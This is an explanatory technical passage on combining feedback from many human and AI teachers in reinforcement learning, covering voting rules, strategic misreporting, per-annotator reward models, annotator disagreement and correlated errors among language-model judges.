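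In one test, GPT-4 simulated teachers with two sets of preferences. As the majority grew to ten times the size of the minority, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Starting from equal groups, MaxMin-RLHF sorted the simulated teachers correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers better than the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Training with a single reward model on equal groups gave 56% and 52%. The comparison used only 50 prompts, and real teachers may not fall into such distinct groups.

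An earlier test with GPT-2 involved less conflict, because a film review can easily be both positive and short. In that test, 80% of simulated teachers wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short reviews.

When groups really do conflict, this rule can make most teachers much worse off to make a few slightly better off. Suppose 99% of teachers value A at 1 and B at 0.52, while the other 1% value A at 0.5 and B at 0.51. The rule picks B because the worst-off group gets 0.51 under B and only 0.5 under A. This cuts the majority's utility from 1 to 0.52 to raise the minority's by 0.01.

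The rule also needs a way to compare scores across groups. A group's comparisons determine only the differences between its scores, so a reward model with ten points added to every score would fit the group's answers equally well. But those ten points could change which group counts as worst off, so the designer has to choose the zero point of each group's scale.

### Ranking every possible policy

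Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, try to avoid comparing the scales of different teachers' rewards by using only the order in which each teacher ranks policies. If a teacher doubled all her rewards, her best policy would stay the same, so nobody could detect the doubling from her behaviour, but it would double her influence on the sum of everyone's rewards.

To deal with the enormous number of possible policies, they describe each one by the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. If a robot has only one situation, in which it chooses among three streets, its three shares add up to 1, so its possible policies form a triangle. Each corner stands for always using the same street, and the centre for using all three equally. With more situations, the shares must also be consistent with each other, since a robot can't keep leaving a street more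 often than it enters it. The possible policies then form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, called the *state-action occupancy polytope*.

Each teacher's reward for a policy is a weighted sum of these shares, so the policies she likes less than a given one lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid. The fraction of the solid's volume on that side is the given policy's percentile in her ranking. Measuring volume replaces counting policies one by one, and rescaling her rewards does not change the volumes.

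Several voting rules also work for choosing a policy. The Borda rule adds up each policy's percentiles across teachers. The *proportional veto core* lets any 60% of teachers rule out 60% of policies, and likewise for other percentages. The max-quantile rule finds the highest percentile that a single policy can give every teacher.

Suppose three residents each want the robot to avoid their own street. Any policy must use some street at least a third of the time. Policies that use that street even more fill at most (2/3)² = 4/9 of the triangle of possible policies, so the resident there prefers the chosen policy to at most 4/9 of the alternatives. Using all three streets equally gives every resident exactly 4/9. Alamdari and colleagues prove that in any problem of this kind, there is a policy that every teacher prefers to at least 1/e (about 37%) of the alternatives.

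The researchers tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Each teacher cared about particular warehouses, and the teachers' penalties had very different scales. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. With five teachers who each cared about one warehouse, maximising total reward gave an index of 0.44 and helping the worst-off teacher gave 0.29, while Borda and max-quantile each gave about 0.02. But the researchers rescaled every teacher's results to run from 0 to 1 before measuring inequality, which favours rules that ignore scale. If the larger penalties had stood for greater real harm, the inspector would have had good reason to respond to them.

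The two-route example shows how much these rules can differ. The policy can now divide its time between A and B, and teachers always pick the route they value more.

| Rule | Time on A | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons (Borda) | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Highest average utility | 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Worst-off group first | 9% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
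| Max-quantile | 50% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Max-quantile divides the time evenly because it uses only each group's order of preference. This avoids comparing scales but does not account for how little the majority cares.

Applying these rules to a large system would be difficult. The warehouse problem has only 243 situations, and the method needs each teacher's full reward function. Some rules are hard to compute even with those functions. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient method can reliably find, or even come close to, the policy that is the first choice of the most teachers.

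### Teachers who misreport

Once teachers know the rule, they may have a reason to lie. In the three-route example, B won with a Borda count of 0.7 against 0.6 for A. The majority, who want A, can claim to prefer C to B. If slightly more than a fifth of all teachers do this, B's count falls below 0.6 and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that a company collecting feedback has to choose its payments, its questions and its aggregation rule with such manipulation in mind.

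*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several teachers and must infer their goals from their demonstrations. The robot tries to maximise the group's total reward, but each teacher wants it to maximise their own. The researchers apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard published in 1973 to the case where the demonstrations matter little in themselves compared with what the robot does later. In that case, a method without randomness can give every teacher a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if one teacher dictates the result or there are just two possible results.

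In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can quickly find a teacher's best lie against a common method that matches the teachers' average behaviour. The lie is usually an exaggeration. Suppose two teachers drive a robot at 1 metre per second and a third wants it to go at 1.2. If she drives at 1.2, the average is only about 1.07, but she can raise it to 1.2 by driving at 1.6.

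Teachers have less reason to lie when their demonstrations have immediate consequences for them, as when a teacher steers a real robot on a real delivery. Fickinger and colleagues represent this by adding w times the reward from the teacher's demonstration to the reward she gets from the robot's later behaviour. For a single choice with whole-number rewards between 0 and M, a dishonest demonstration loses her at least w and gains her at most M, so honesty is the best strategy whenever w is greater than M. Smaller weights also help. When three teachers vote for their favourite among three options, the share of possible preferences that leaves room for useful lies falls from a third to a ninth as w rises from 0 to 1.

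Repeating the demonstrations has a similar effect. The earlier *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* paper considers a robot that watches each teacher choose many times and then makes one choice by plurality. If no option is worth more than 1 to any teacher, and each teacher's favourite is worth at least 0.1 more to them than their next best, honesty is the best strategy when each teacher gives more than 20 demonstrations. A shared policy weakens this protection. If 100 robots will each make the choice, a teacher gains 100 times as much from a successful lie, and by the same reasoning each teacher would have to give more than 2,000 demonstrations for honesty to remain the best strategy.

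Even honest demonstrations don't show how strongly a teacher prefers an option. The same paper proves that a robot watching several perfectly rational teachers before committing to one option can keep losing average utility indefinitely, because each teacher demonstrates only a favourite. This loss disappears with a single teacher.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to comparisons and shows that teachers can sometimes gain by lying under existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF. With a method that maximises average utility, even one dishonest teacher can make the policy almost worthless. In the paper's example, she pretends to care strongly about a feature of the robot's behaviour that matters to nobody, to pull the policy towards what she really wants.

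Ruling out lies completely can also reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method under which honesty is always best can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the highest possible average utility, where k is the number of teachers. With ten teachers, that is 10%. The proof again uses Gibbard's result, since a method that follows one teacher may fail the other nine.

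Designers could instead pay teachers to answer truthfully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that base each person's payment on how their answers relate to other people's, so that truthful answers earn the most even when nobody can check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications and propose using medians. In the speed example, the median of 1, 1 and 1.6 is still 1, so the third teacher gains nothing by exaggerating. The method estimates how much each teacher cares about each feature of the robot's behaviour and takes the median for each feature. Because those estimates are uncertain, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the plausible medians.

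If each teacher provides enough comparisons, a teacher can gain little by lying. If there are also many teachers, the policy approaches the best average. This guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the policy can adjust every feature independently of the others. The assumption fails, for example, for a delivery company whose safer routes are always slower.

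## Keeping a separate model of each teacher

Most voting rules require each teacher's individual preferences, but ordinary training loses them when it pools the teachers' feedback. Suppose the resident gives a delivery robot +1 for taking the busy street and the shopkeeper gives it −1. The sum is zero, the same as if neither cared, so no later calculation can distinguish the two cases.

The alternative is to learn a separate model of each teacher's preferences and combine the models only when an agent has to act. The agents can still share one policy, but its output depends on whom the agent is serving. If a teacher leaves, or the designer chooses a different voting rule, the system can recombine the models without new feedback.

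### Giving each teacher a fixed amount of vote

Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a home entertainment system that picks television programmes for whoever is in the room. If its reward is the number of people paying attention, a reward of 2 does not show which two people are watching. If each resident instead had a dial for sending rewards, people could gain influence by sending larger numbers.

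Shelton's algorithm gives every teacher the same limited amount of vote. The policy is the weighted average of the votes:

π(a | o) = Σⱼ αⱼ(o) vⱼ(a | o) / Σⱼ αⱼ(o)

Here vⱼ(a | o) is the share of teacher j's vote that goes to action a after observation o, and αⱼ(o) is the effort she puts into that observation. Her efforts add up to 1 across all observations, so putting more into one leaves less for the others. The sums cover only the teachers who are present.

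The teachers do not cast these votes themselves. The system tries out various policies, records the average reward each teacher gives, and fits a simple model of how satisfied teacher j would be with any policy π:

Rⱼ(π) = bⱼ − cⱼ Σₒ βⱼ(o) Σₐ pⱼ(a | o) ln[pⱼ(a | o) / π(a | o)]

In this model pⱼ is the teacher's preferred policy and βⱼ(o) is how much she cares about observation o. The inner sum is zero when the actual policy matches her preferred one, and it grows as the two move apart. The system then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of votes in which no teacher could do better by changing only her own votes. A teacher gains nothing by doubling all her rewards, because this doubles bⱼ and cⱼ but does not change her best vote.

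The system has to store teachers' preferences rather than their votes, because a vote makes sense only as a response to the other votes. Suppose one teacher wants a robot always to turn left and another wants it to turn each way half the time. At equilibrium, the first votes entirely for left and the second entirely for right, which produces the even split the second teacher wants. If the first teacher quit and the system kept using the second teacher's old vote, the robot would always turn right. Recomputing the equilibrium from the second teacher's stored preferences keeps the even split.

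Shelton's one-way-door problem shows why simpler ways of combining teachers fail. An agent moves along a row of nine positions with a one-way door at each end. After going through either door, it must return to the middle by a separate corridor. One source rewards the agent for going through the left door, and the other rewards it for going through the right door. Each move goes the wrong way 10% of the time.

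If the designer adds the two rewards, going round the left loop forever earns as much as any other plan. The agent then has no reason to use the right loop, so it may never serve one of the sources except by an occasional accidental step. Averaging the two sources' ideal policies also fails. One policy goes left everywhere in the row and the other goes right, so their average goes either way with equal probability at every position. An agent that starts in the middle and follows this average needs 16 steps on average to reach a door, compared with about 5 if it picks a direction and sticks to it.

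At the equilibrium, both sources put most of their effort into the middle position, where they disagree and both have much at stake. Closer to the left door, the source on the right has much less at stake, so the other source determines the agent's direction with little effort. The agent therefore picks a direction at random in the middle and then quickly completes the loop on that side, which serves both sources. When Shelton removed one source, the agent switched to the other's ideal policy without further learning.

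Shelton also argues that since the system already votes in each source's best interest, no source could do better by lying about its rewards. But the equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one source's votes while the others stay fixed, and a source that lies about its rewards may change the other sources' votes as well. The satisfaction model also assumes that each source has a single best policy, so it breaks down when two quite different policies would satisfy a source equally, as can happen once the agent has a memory.

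### Cobot

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) tried separate models on a real community with Cobot, a chat program in the text-based virtual world LambdaMOO. Cobot spent most of its time in a public Living Room with five to twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or start one of two kinds of "roll call", a local word game in which people sign up to a sentiment such as being tired of a news story.

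Anyone could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. Cobot also counted gestures users already made to each other, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker feedback. From May to October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions.

Isbell and colleagues gave each user a separate *value function*, an estimate of how much future reward from that user each action would bring. Cobot then acted on a mixture of the policies it had learned for the users present. They had three reasons. First, they thought the users' identity was too important for Cobot to have to discover from the data. Second, they needed Cobot to learn quickly, since people would stop training a program that did not respond. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, put feedback at under 700 examples a month, and a single value function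 would have had to represent the presence or absence of some 250 people. Third, they expected a few users to do much of the training and did not want those users to control Cobot's behaviour when others were in the room.

They were right about the last point. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it at least 50 times. One of them, "User M", gave it 594 times, almost a fifth of the total. User M loved roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for this user chose them 99% of the time. "User S", who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for that user chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When either user was in the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what that user liked, and it shifted back when they left.

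Some of the learned preferences depended on the situation. "User O" disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several. "User P" followed Cobot to its usually empty home room to train it there, and seemed to want different behaviour from it in private.

Cobot's average reward still fell over the five months, which would normally mean learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. Users got bored, so an action that amused them in May could annoy them by August. Users also gave less feedback, positive or negative, once Cobot behaved as they wished. Users M and S both gave less feedback, and Cobot's policies for them closely matched the pattern of their rewards. A designer who watched only the average would have concluded that Cobot was getting worse for the users it had learned to please. The same could happen with any fleet or chatbot whose teachers are volunteers.

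The experiment did not compare Cobot with a pooled version, so it does not show how much the separate models helped. Their main weakness was that the learned policy stayed close to random for the vast majority of users, partly because those users had given little feedback.

### One output per annotator

Later systems reduce this problem by sharing most of the learning across teachers. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model to predict which social media posts each of 18 annotators would call hate speech. The model used the same layers for all annotators to turn a post into a list of numbers, and a small output layer, or *head*, for each annotator to turn those numbers into a prediction of that annotator's label. Each annotator's labels trained their own head and the shared layers, which also learned from everyone else's labels.

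To compare this with ordinary training, the researchers had each method predict the majority verdict on 27,665 posts, most of which only about three people had labelled. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A model trained directly on majority verdicts scored 57.3, and taking the majority of the 18 heads' predictions scored 59.5. Modelling the annotators separately therefore gave better predictions even of the majority verdict. A likely reason is that the majority can judge the same phrase hateful in one post and harmless in another merely because different people labelled the two posts.

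A set of 18 separate models scored only 53.5, because each model learned from a single annotator's labels. The set also took about seven times as long to train as the model with 18 heads. On a second dataset, in which 82 people labelled six emotions, the separate heads beat majority training on only two. After Davani and colleagues dropped everyone with 1,000 labels or fewer, the heads beat it on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

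The heads also show when the annotators would probably disagree. In the hate-speech data, the spread of their predictions averaged 0.05 when the majority prediction was right and 0.17 when it was wrong, where the maximum possible spread is 0.25. A system could send the posts with the widest spread to a human moderator. This would miss some mistakes, because the heads sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

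Giving each teacher its own head takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of teachers. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) instead learns a short list of numbers for each annotator and feeds it into one shared model along with the text.

### Choosing a jury

Even when a system can predict each teacher's answer, somebody has to decide whose answers count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) leaves this to the person who deploys the system. Its dataset has 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280 on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The raters also gave details such as their gender, race and politics.

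The method works like this:

1. The designer specifies a jury, for example twelve seats split evenly between men and women.
2. For each new comment, the system draws many juries that fit the description from the pool of real raters.
3. It predicts the score each juror would give and averages the scores within each jury.
4. It reports the median of the juries' averages, and how much the juries differed.

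The designer can also give women more seats on the jury when a comment is about women, or ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

Gordon and colleagues' jury learning model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that gives one score per comment. A version given only the raters' groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling people as individuals. The ordinary model was also much less accurate for Black raters (an error of 1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), a gap that almost disappeared with jury learning (0.65 and 0.62).

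Jury learning predicted the average verdict of ten real raters with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model. Part of that advantage comes from knowing who the ten raters were, because the average of such a small panel depends heavily on who is on it.

The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the juries of 16. These had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of raters. They changed the verdict on 14% of comments, though this does not show which verdicts were better. The jurors never see the comments, so a system can report the verdict of "six women and six men" when none of the twelve has expressed an opinion.

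### Reward models that adapt to a new person

A chatbot mostly serves people who had no part in its training, so it needs some way to learn a new person's preferences quickly. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, start from a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A chatbot that does not distinguish between users can satisfy at most 51% of them, while one that knows who is asking could satisfy everybody. More generally, if z is the probability that a given user prefers the first answer, and E is the average over users, then

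E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

The left side is the success rate when the system chooses after learning who the user is, and the right side is the best rate it can achieve by choosing beforehand. The two are equal when all users tend to prefer the same option.

Their reward model has the form

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h

Here φ(x, y) is a list of features of answer y to prompt x, learned from everyone's comparisons, and w_h is a list of weights for how much person h likes or dislikes each feature. To adapt to a new person, the system keeps φ fixed and fits only w_h, which is a small and well-understood statistical problem.

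Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the error depends on the number of people, m, and the number of comparisons from each, n. For large m, their limit on the gap between the error in training and the error across the whole population shrinks roughly in proportion to

√[(W/n + B)/m]

where W is how much the error varies within one person's answers and B is how much it varies between people. More comparisons from the same people reduce only the first term. With a fixed budget of k = mn comparisons, the expression becomes √[(W + nB)/k], which is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. But a single comparison says very little about that person's own weights, so a designer has to balance breadth against depth.

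The main experiments used simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new person, the model predicted that person's choices correctly about 70% of the time. The researchers also trained an ordinary pooled model and then fitted personal weights to its features, but this did no better than the pooled model alone. The pooled model had not learned the features on which people differed, and later personal feedback could not supply them. This is some of the most direct evidence for keeping teachers separate from the start.

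The advantage was less consistent with more realistic data. Barreto and colleagues simulated the users with existing reward models, each trained on many real people's preferences, and removed the examples on which these models mostly agreed. The adaptive model then matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. They also show that when people want the same thing, a single model is often better because it needs less data.

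Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a harder test from 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question had two answers, one that met the user's own criteria and one made to miss them. The best model they tested, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Four methods designed for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%, below many general reward models.

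The main test shows little about how well those four methods learn about a person, because it left out the users' histories and included only one question from each user. Human raters also found the answers that missed the criteria slightly less helpful in general, so a model could beat chance without any information about the user. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues gave the reward models the raw histories, and accuracy fell. When another model first turned each history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level.

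### Too little feedback from each teacher

The main practical objection is that most teachers give very little feedback. In the dataset of chatbot conversations used in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), 1,287 people contributed about six dialogues each, even after the researchers removed everyone with fewer than six. Suppose each dialogue yields one choice between a short answer and a long one. A person with no preference would choose the same kind at least five times out of six with probability 14/64, or 22%. If nobody in that dataset cared about length, about 280 people would still appear to have a clear preference.

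More elaborate models can make this worse. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) adapted several reward models to simulated users, with 50 examples for each user. Two models that combine several specialised reward components became less accurate after this, while a version that uses only a few components at a time improved.

One remedy is to group similar teachers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trains models for clusters of annotators who tend to agree, as well as for individuals. Grouping gives each model more data, but it may lose much of the benefit of modelling individuals. When Gordon and colleagues used only people's groups, they got less than a third of the improvement they got from modelling individuals. Clusters based on agreement may do better than demographic groups.

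Another remedy is to track uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a range of plausible weights for a new user from a few examples, rather than a single set. A system could then rely on the group's preferences until it had learned more about the individual.

A system can also learn from material people have already produced. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, have a language model write many candidate answers and train a small network to pick the one closest to what the user would have written. The network reads the language model's internal summary of the user's history, so it needs no comparisons from that user and no separate weights for each person. It chose better than four general reward models on all nine datasets, although it is more than two hundred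 times smaller. They measured success by overlap with the user's own wording, which suits writing in someone's voice but is a poor guide to what a person wants from a robot.

### Privacy

A model of one teacher records that person's opinions and can also predict opinions they never gave, whereas pooled feedback hides who said what. Davani and colleagues warn that such models are especially sensitive when the opinions are about hate speech and the pool of annotators is small. They add that a company could use the separate heads to find and remove the annotators who disagree most with the majority, which would leave minorities worse off than ordinary majority voting does.

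Removing names helps only partly, since a distinctive pattern of answers may still identify someone in a small team. Barreto and colleagues' design adds some protection because a new person's weights are few enough to learn locally, while a central computer trains the shared features. Isbell and colleagues let LambdaMOO users opt out of the statistics Cobot kept about who interacted with whom. A warehouse operator whose corrections train a fleet may not be able to opt out, and her employer might want to use the model of her to judge her work.

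### Actions that affect everyone

Personal models work best when each agent serves one person at a time, as when a chatbot gives two users different answers. A delivery robot can take only one route per trip. If people disagree about whether it should take the busy street or the quiet one, they still have to make a collective choice, even when each person has a separate model.

The systems in this section make that choice differently. Shelton gives everyone present an equal vote, so a shopkeeper whose living depends on the street counts the same as a resident who barely notices the robots. Cobot also counted only the people in the room, which is reasonable for conversation but would ignore residents who were asleep when the robots went past. Jury learning lets the designer choose, which gives them a great deal of power.

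Taking turns can sometimes reduce the conflict. In the one-way-door problem, for example, the agent serves one source on one trip and the other on the next. But an online forum has to either remove a comment or leave it up for everyone. Even with better predictions of how each member would vote, the forum still has to choose whom to put on the jury.

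## Why teachers disagree, and when their agreement misleads

Suppose two operators watch a delivery robot wait eight seconds at a kerb, and one rates the wait as good while the other rates it as bad. If one of them misjudged the traffic, that operator's ratings should count for less. If one cares more about speed, the designer needs a voting rule or a separate model of each operator. If nobody told them whether the parcel was urgent, the designer should ask a clearer question. The best way to combine teachers' answers depends on why they disagree, and the designer often can't tell why from the answers alone.

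### How often people disagree

People who compare chatbot answers disagree roughly a third of the time. *The Human Factor* (Páez Franco, 2024) cites agreement rates of 63% between researchers and crowd workers at Anthropic and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, 16 people compared pairs of answers, with four judgements per pair. All 16 had passed a test with obvious answers, but they still agreed 67% of the time, ranging from 60% to 74% depending on the type of task.

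People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were least consistent when their first preference was slight.

These figures are closer than they look. Suppose everyone has the same true preference about each pair but reports it correctly only 80% of the time. Two answers about the same pair then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whether they come from one person or two. So people could agree only about two thirds of the time even if they all wanted the same thing. This comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks and allowed ties.

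### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets of human preferences. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. After setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, the researchers found that judges preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

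They developed a list of causes from 100 of these disputes in each dataset. A dispute could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Difference between the answers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Different readings of an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
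| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because its categories describe how the two answers differ, not why the annotators disagreed. If an annotator clicks the wrong button when comparing a long answer with a short one, the dispute still looks like a disagreement about length. But the table does show that factual errors in the answers explain only a minority of disputes, so better fact-checking by annotators would leave most disputes unresolved.

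Standard training barely accounts for these disputes. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge pairs from MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. Ordinary reward models were slightly worse than chance at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer ranked a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random agreed one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary reward model. The two models predicted which answer people preferred equally well. The first model learned from ties and from the strength of each preference. The earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues uses neither, and on this dataset it predicted the preferred answer only 53% of the time.

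A judge that always picks a winner can also penalise sensible behaviour. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests to chatbots. In six of the 50, the request was unclear and one chatbot asked what the user meant. The AI judge marked that chatbot down in five of those six cases.

### Telling mistakes from preferences

Suppose 80% of teachers' answers favour a robot passing an obstacle on the left. Every teacher may want it to go left but answer wrongly a fifth of the time, or a fifth of the teachers may want it to go right and nobody makes mistakes. If each teacher answers only once, both explanations predict the same data, so adding more teachers cannot show which is correct.

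Páez Franco's experiments have this problem. He simulated conflict between people by reversing some answers at random, which is also how one would simulate carelessness. Reversing a quarter of the answers made a simulated moon lander and a walking robot perform significantly worse. But the result is weak evidence about conflicts of values, since real people with different values would disagree in consistent ways.

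Asking each teacher the same question twice helps show whether teachers disagree because they answer carelessly or because they want different things. If everyone wants left but answers carelessly, a teacher's two answers match 68% of the time. If everyone answers carefully but some want right, each teacher's two answers always match. But repeating the question doesn't reveal a mistake that a teacher makes every time. A teacher who sees a mirrored camera image and always says "right" by mistake gives the same answers as one who wants the robot to go right.

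Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the problem with a model from survey research. Teacher j's answer about item k on occasion t depends, in simplified form, on

mₖ + dⱼₖ + bₖ + hⱼ + eⱼₖₜ

Here mₖ is the shared answer and dⱼₖ is how far the teacher's own view of the right answer departs from it. The item's difficulty, bₖ, and the teacher's general tendency to make mistakes, hⱼ, are sources of error. The last term, eⱼₖₜ, is a momentary lapse. Repeating a question averages out the lapses but leaves the other terms unchanged, so a difference of view can still look like a persistent error.

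Asking for reasons provides some of the missing evidence. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators could choose more than one label, and they explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation for it.

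Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations, but 38% of the items had at least one label that counted as an error. Removing those labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average number of labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the disagreement remained. The study used items chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so disagreement may be rarer elsewhere. Annotators may also have changed their minds because they saw what others wrote, in which case some of these "errors" were moves towards the majority.

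Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data using two definitions of error. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, the odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items. When they instead counted cases where annotators later rejected their own explanations, the odds were about a third lower. So annotators often disagreed about ambiguous items without thinking they had made a mistake. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations.

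Items with a known answer also help explain why an operator disagrees. An operator who always notices dropped parcels but disagrees with the others about which street to take probably has different priorities. One who misses half the drops may be inattentive in general. This test is only suggestive, since someone can be good at spotting drops and bad at judging traffic.

### How many votes a panel is worth

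Agreement can mislead as well. Ten teachers who make the same mistakes are no better than one, and this is a particular worry with AI teachers, many of which learned from similar data. Suppose each of n teachers' errors has variance V, and each pair of teachers' errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

(V/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For independent teachers ρ is zero, and the variance is V/n. The number of independent teachers who would give the same variance as the real panel is therefore

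n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten judges with ρ = 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent judges, and a hundred are worth 1.98. A panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent judges, which is two here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The judges labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset.

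The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

The "wrong" answer may have been defensible on some ambiguous items. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges. In a separate test, where the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, it was worth 1.99. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between them.

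Weighting teachers by reliability did little to help. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly worse than a simple majority, because it assumes that teachers err independently, so it can treat a shared error as the truth. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, though a designer needs some correct answers to know which judge is best. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

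The effective number is only a summary, because correlations between pairs do not determine how often everyone is wrong together. For example, three judges might each be wrong half the time, with the third wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of them err independently, yet all three are wrong on a quarter of questions. If the third is instead wrong exactly when one of the first two is wrong and the other is right, each pair is still independent, but all three are never wrong together.

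Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that shared failures are more common than pairwise correlations suggest. 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The observed figure is uncertain because it comes from so few problems. No vote among these models could have solved those 17 problems, since none of them had the right answer.

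### Why AI judges share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

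A judge with the same misconceptions as the model it is grading will accept that model's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underestimated stronger models, sometimes marking correct answers wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' answers coincide beyond what their accuracy would predict:

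similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

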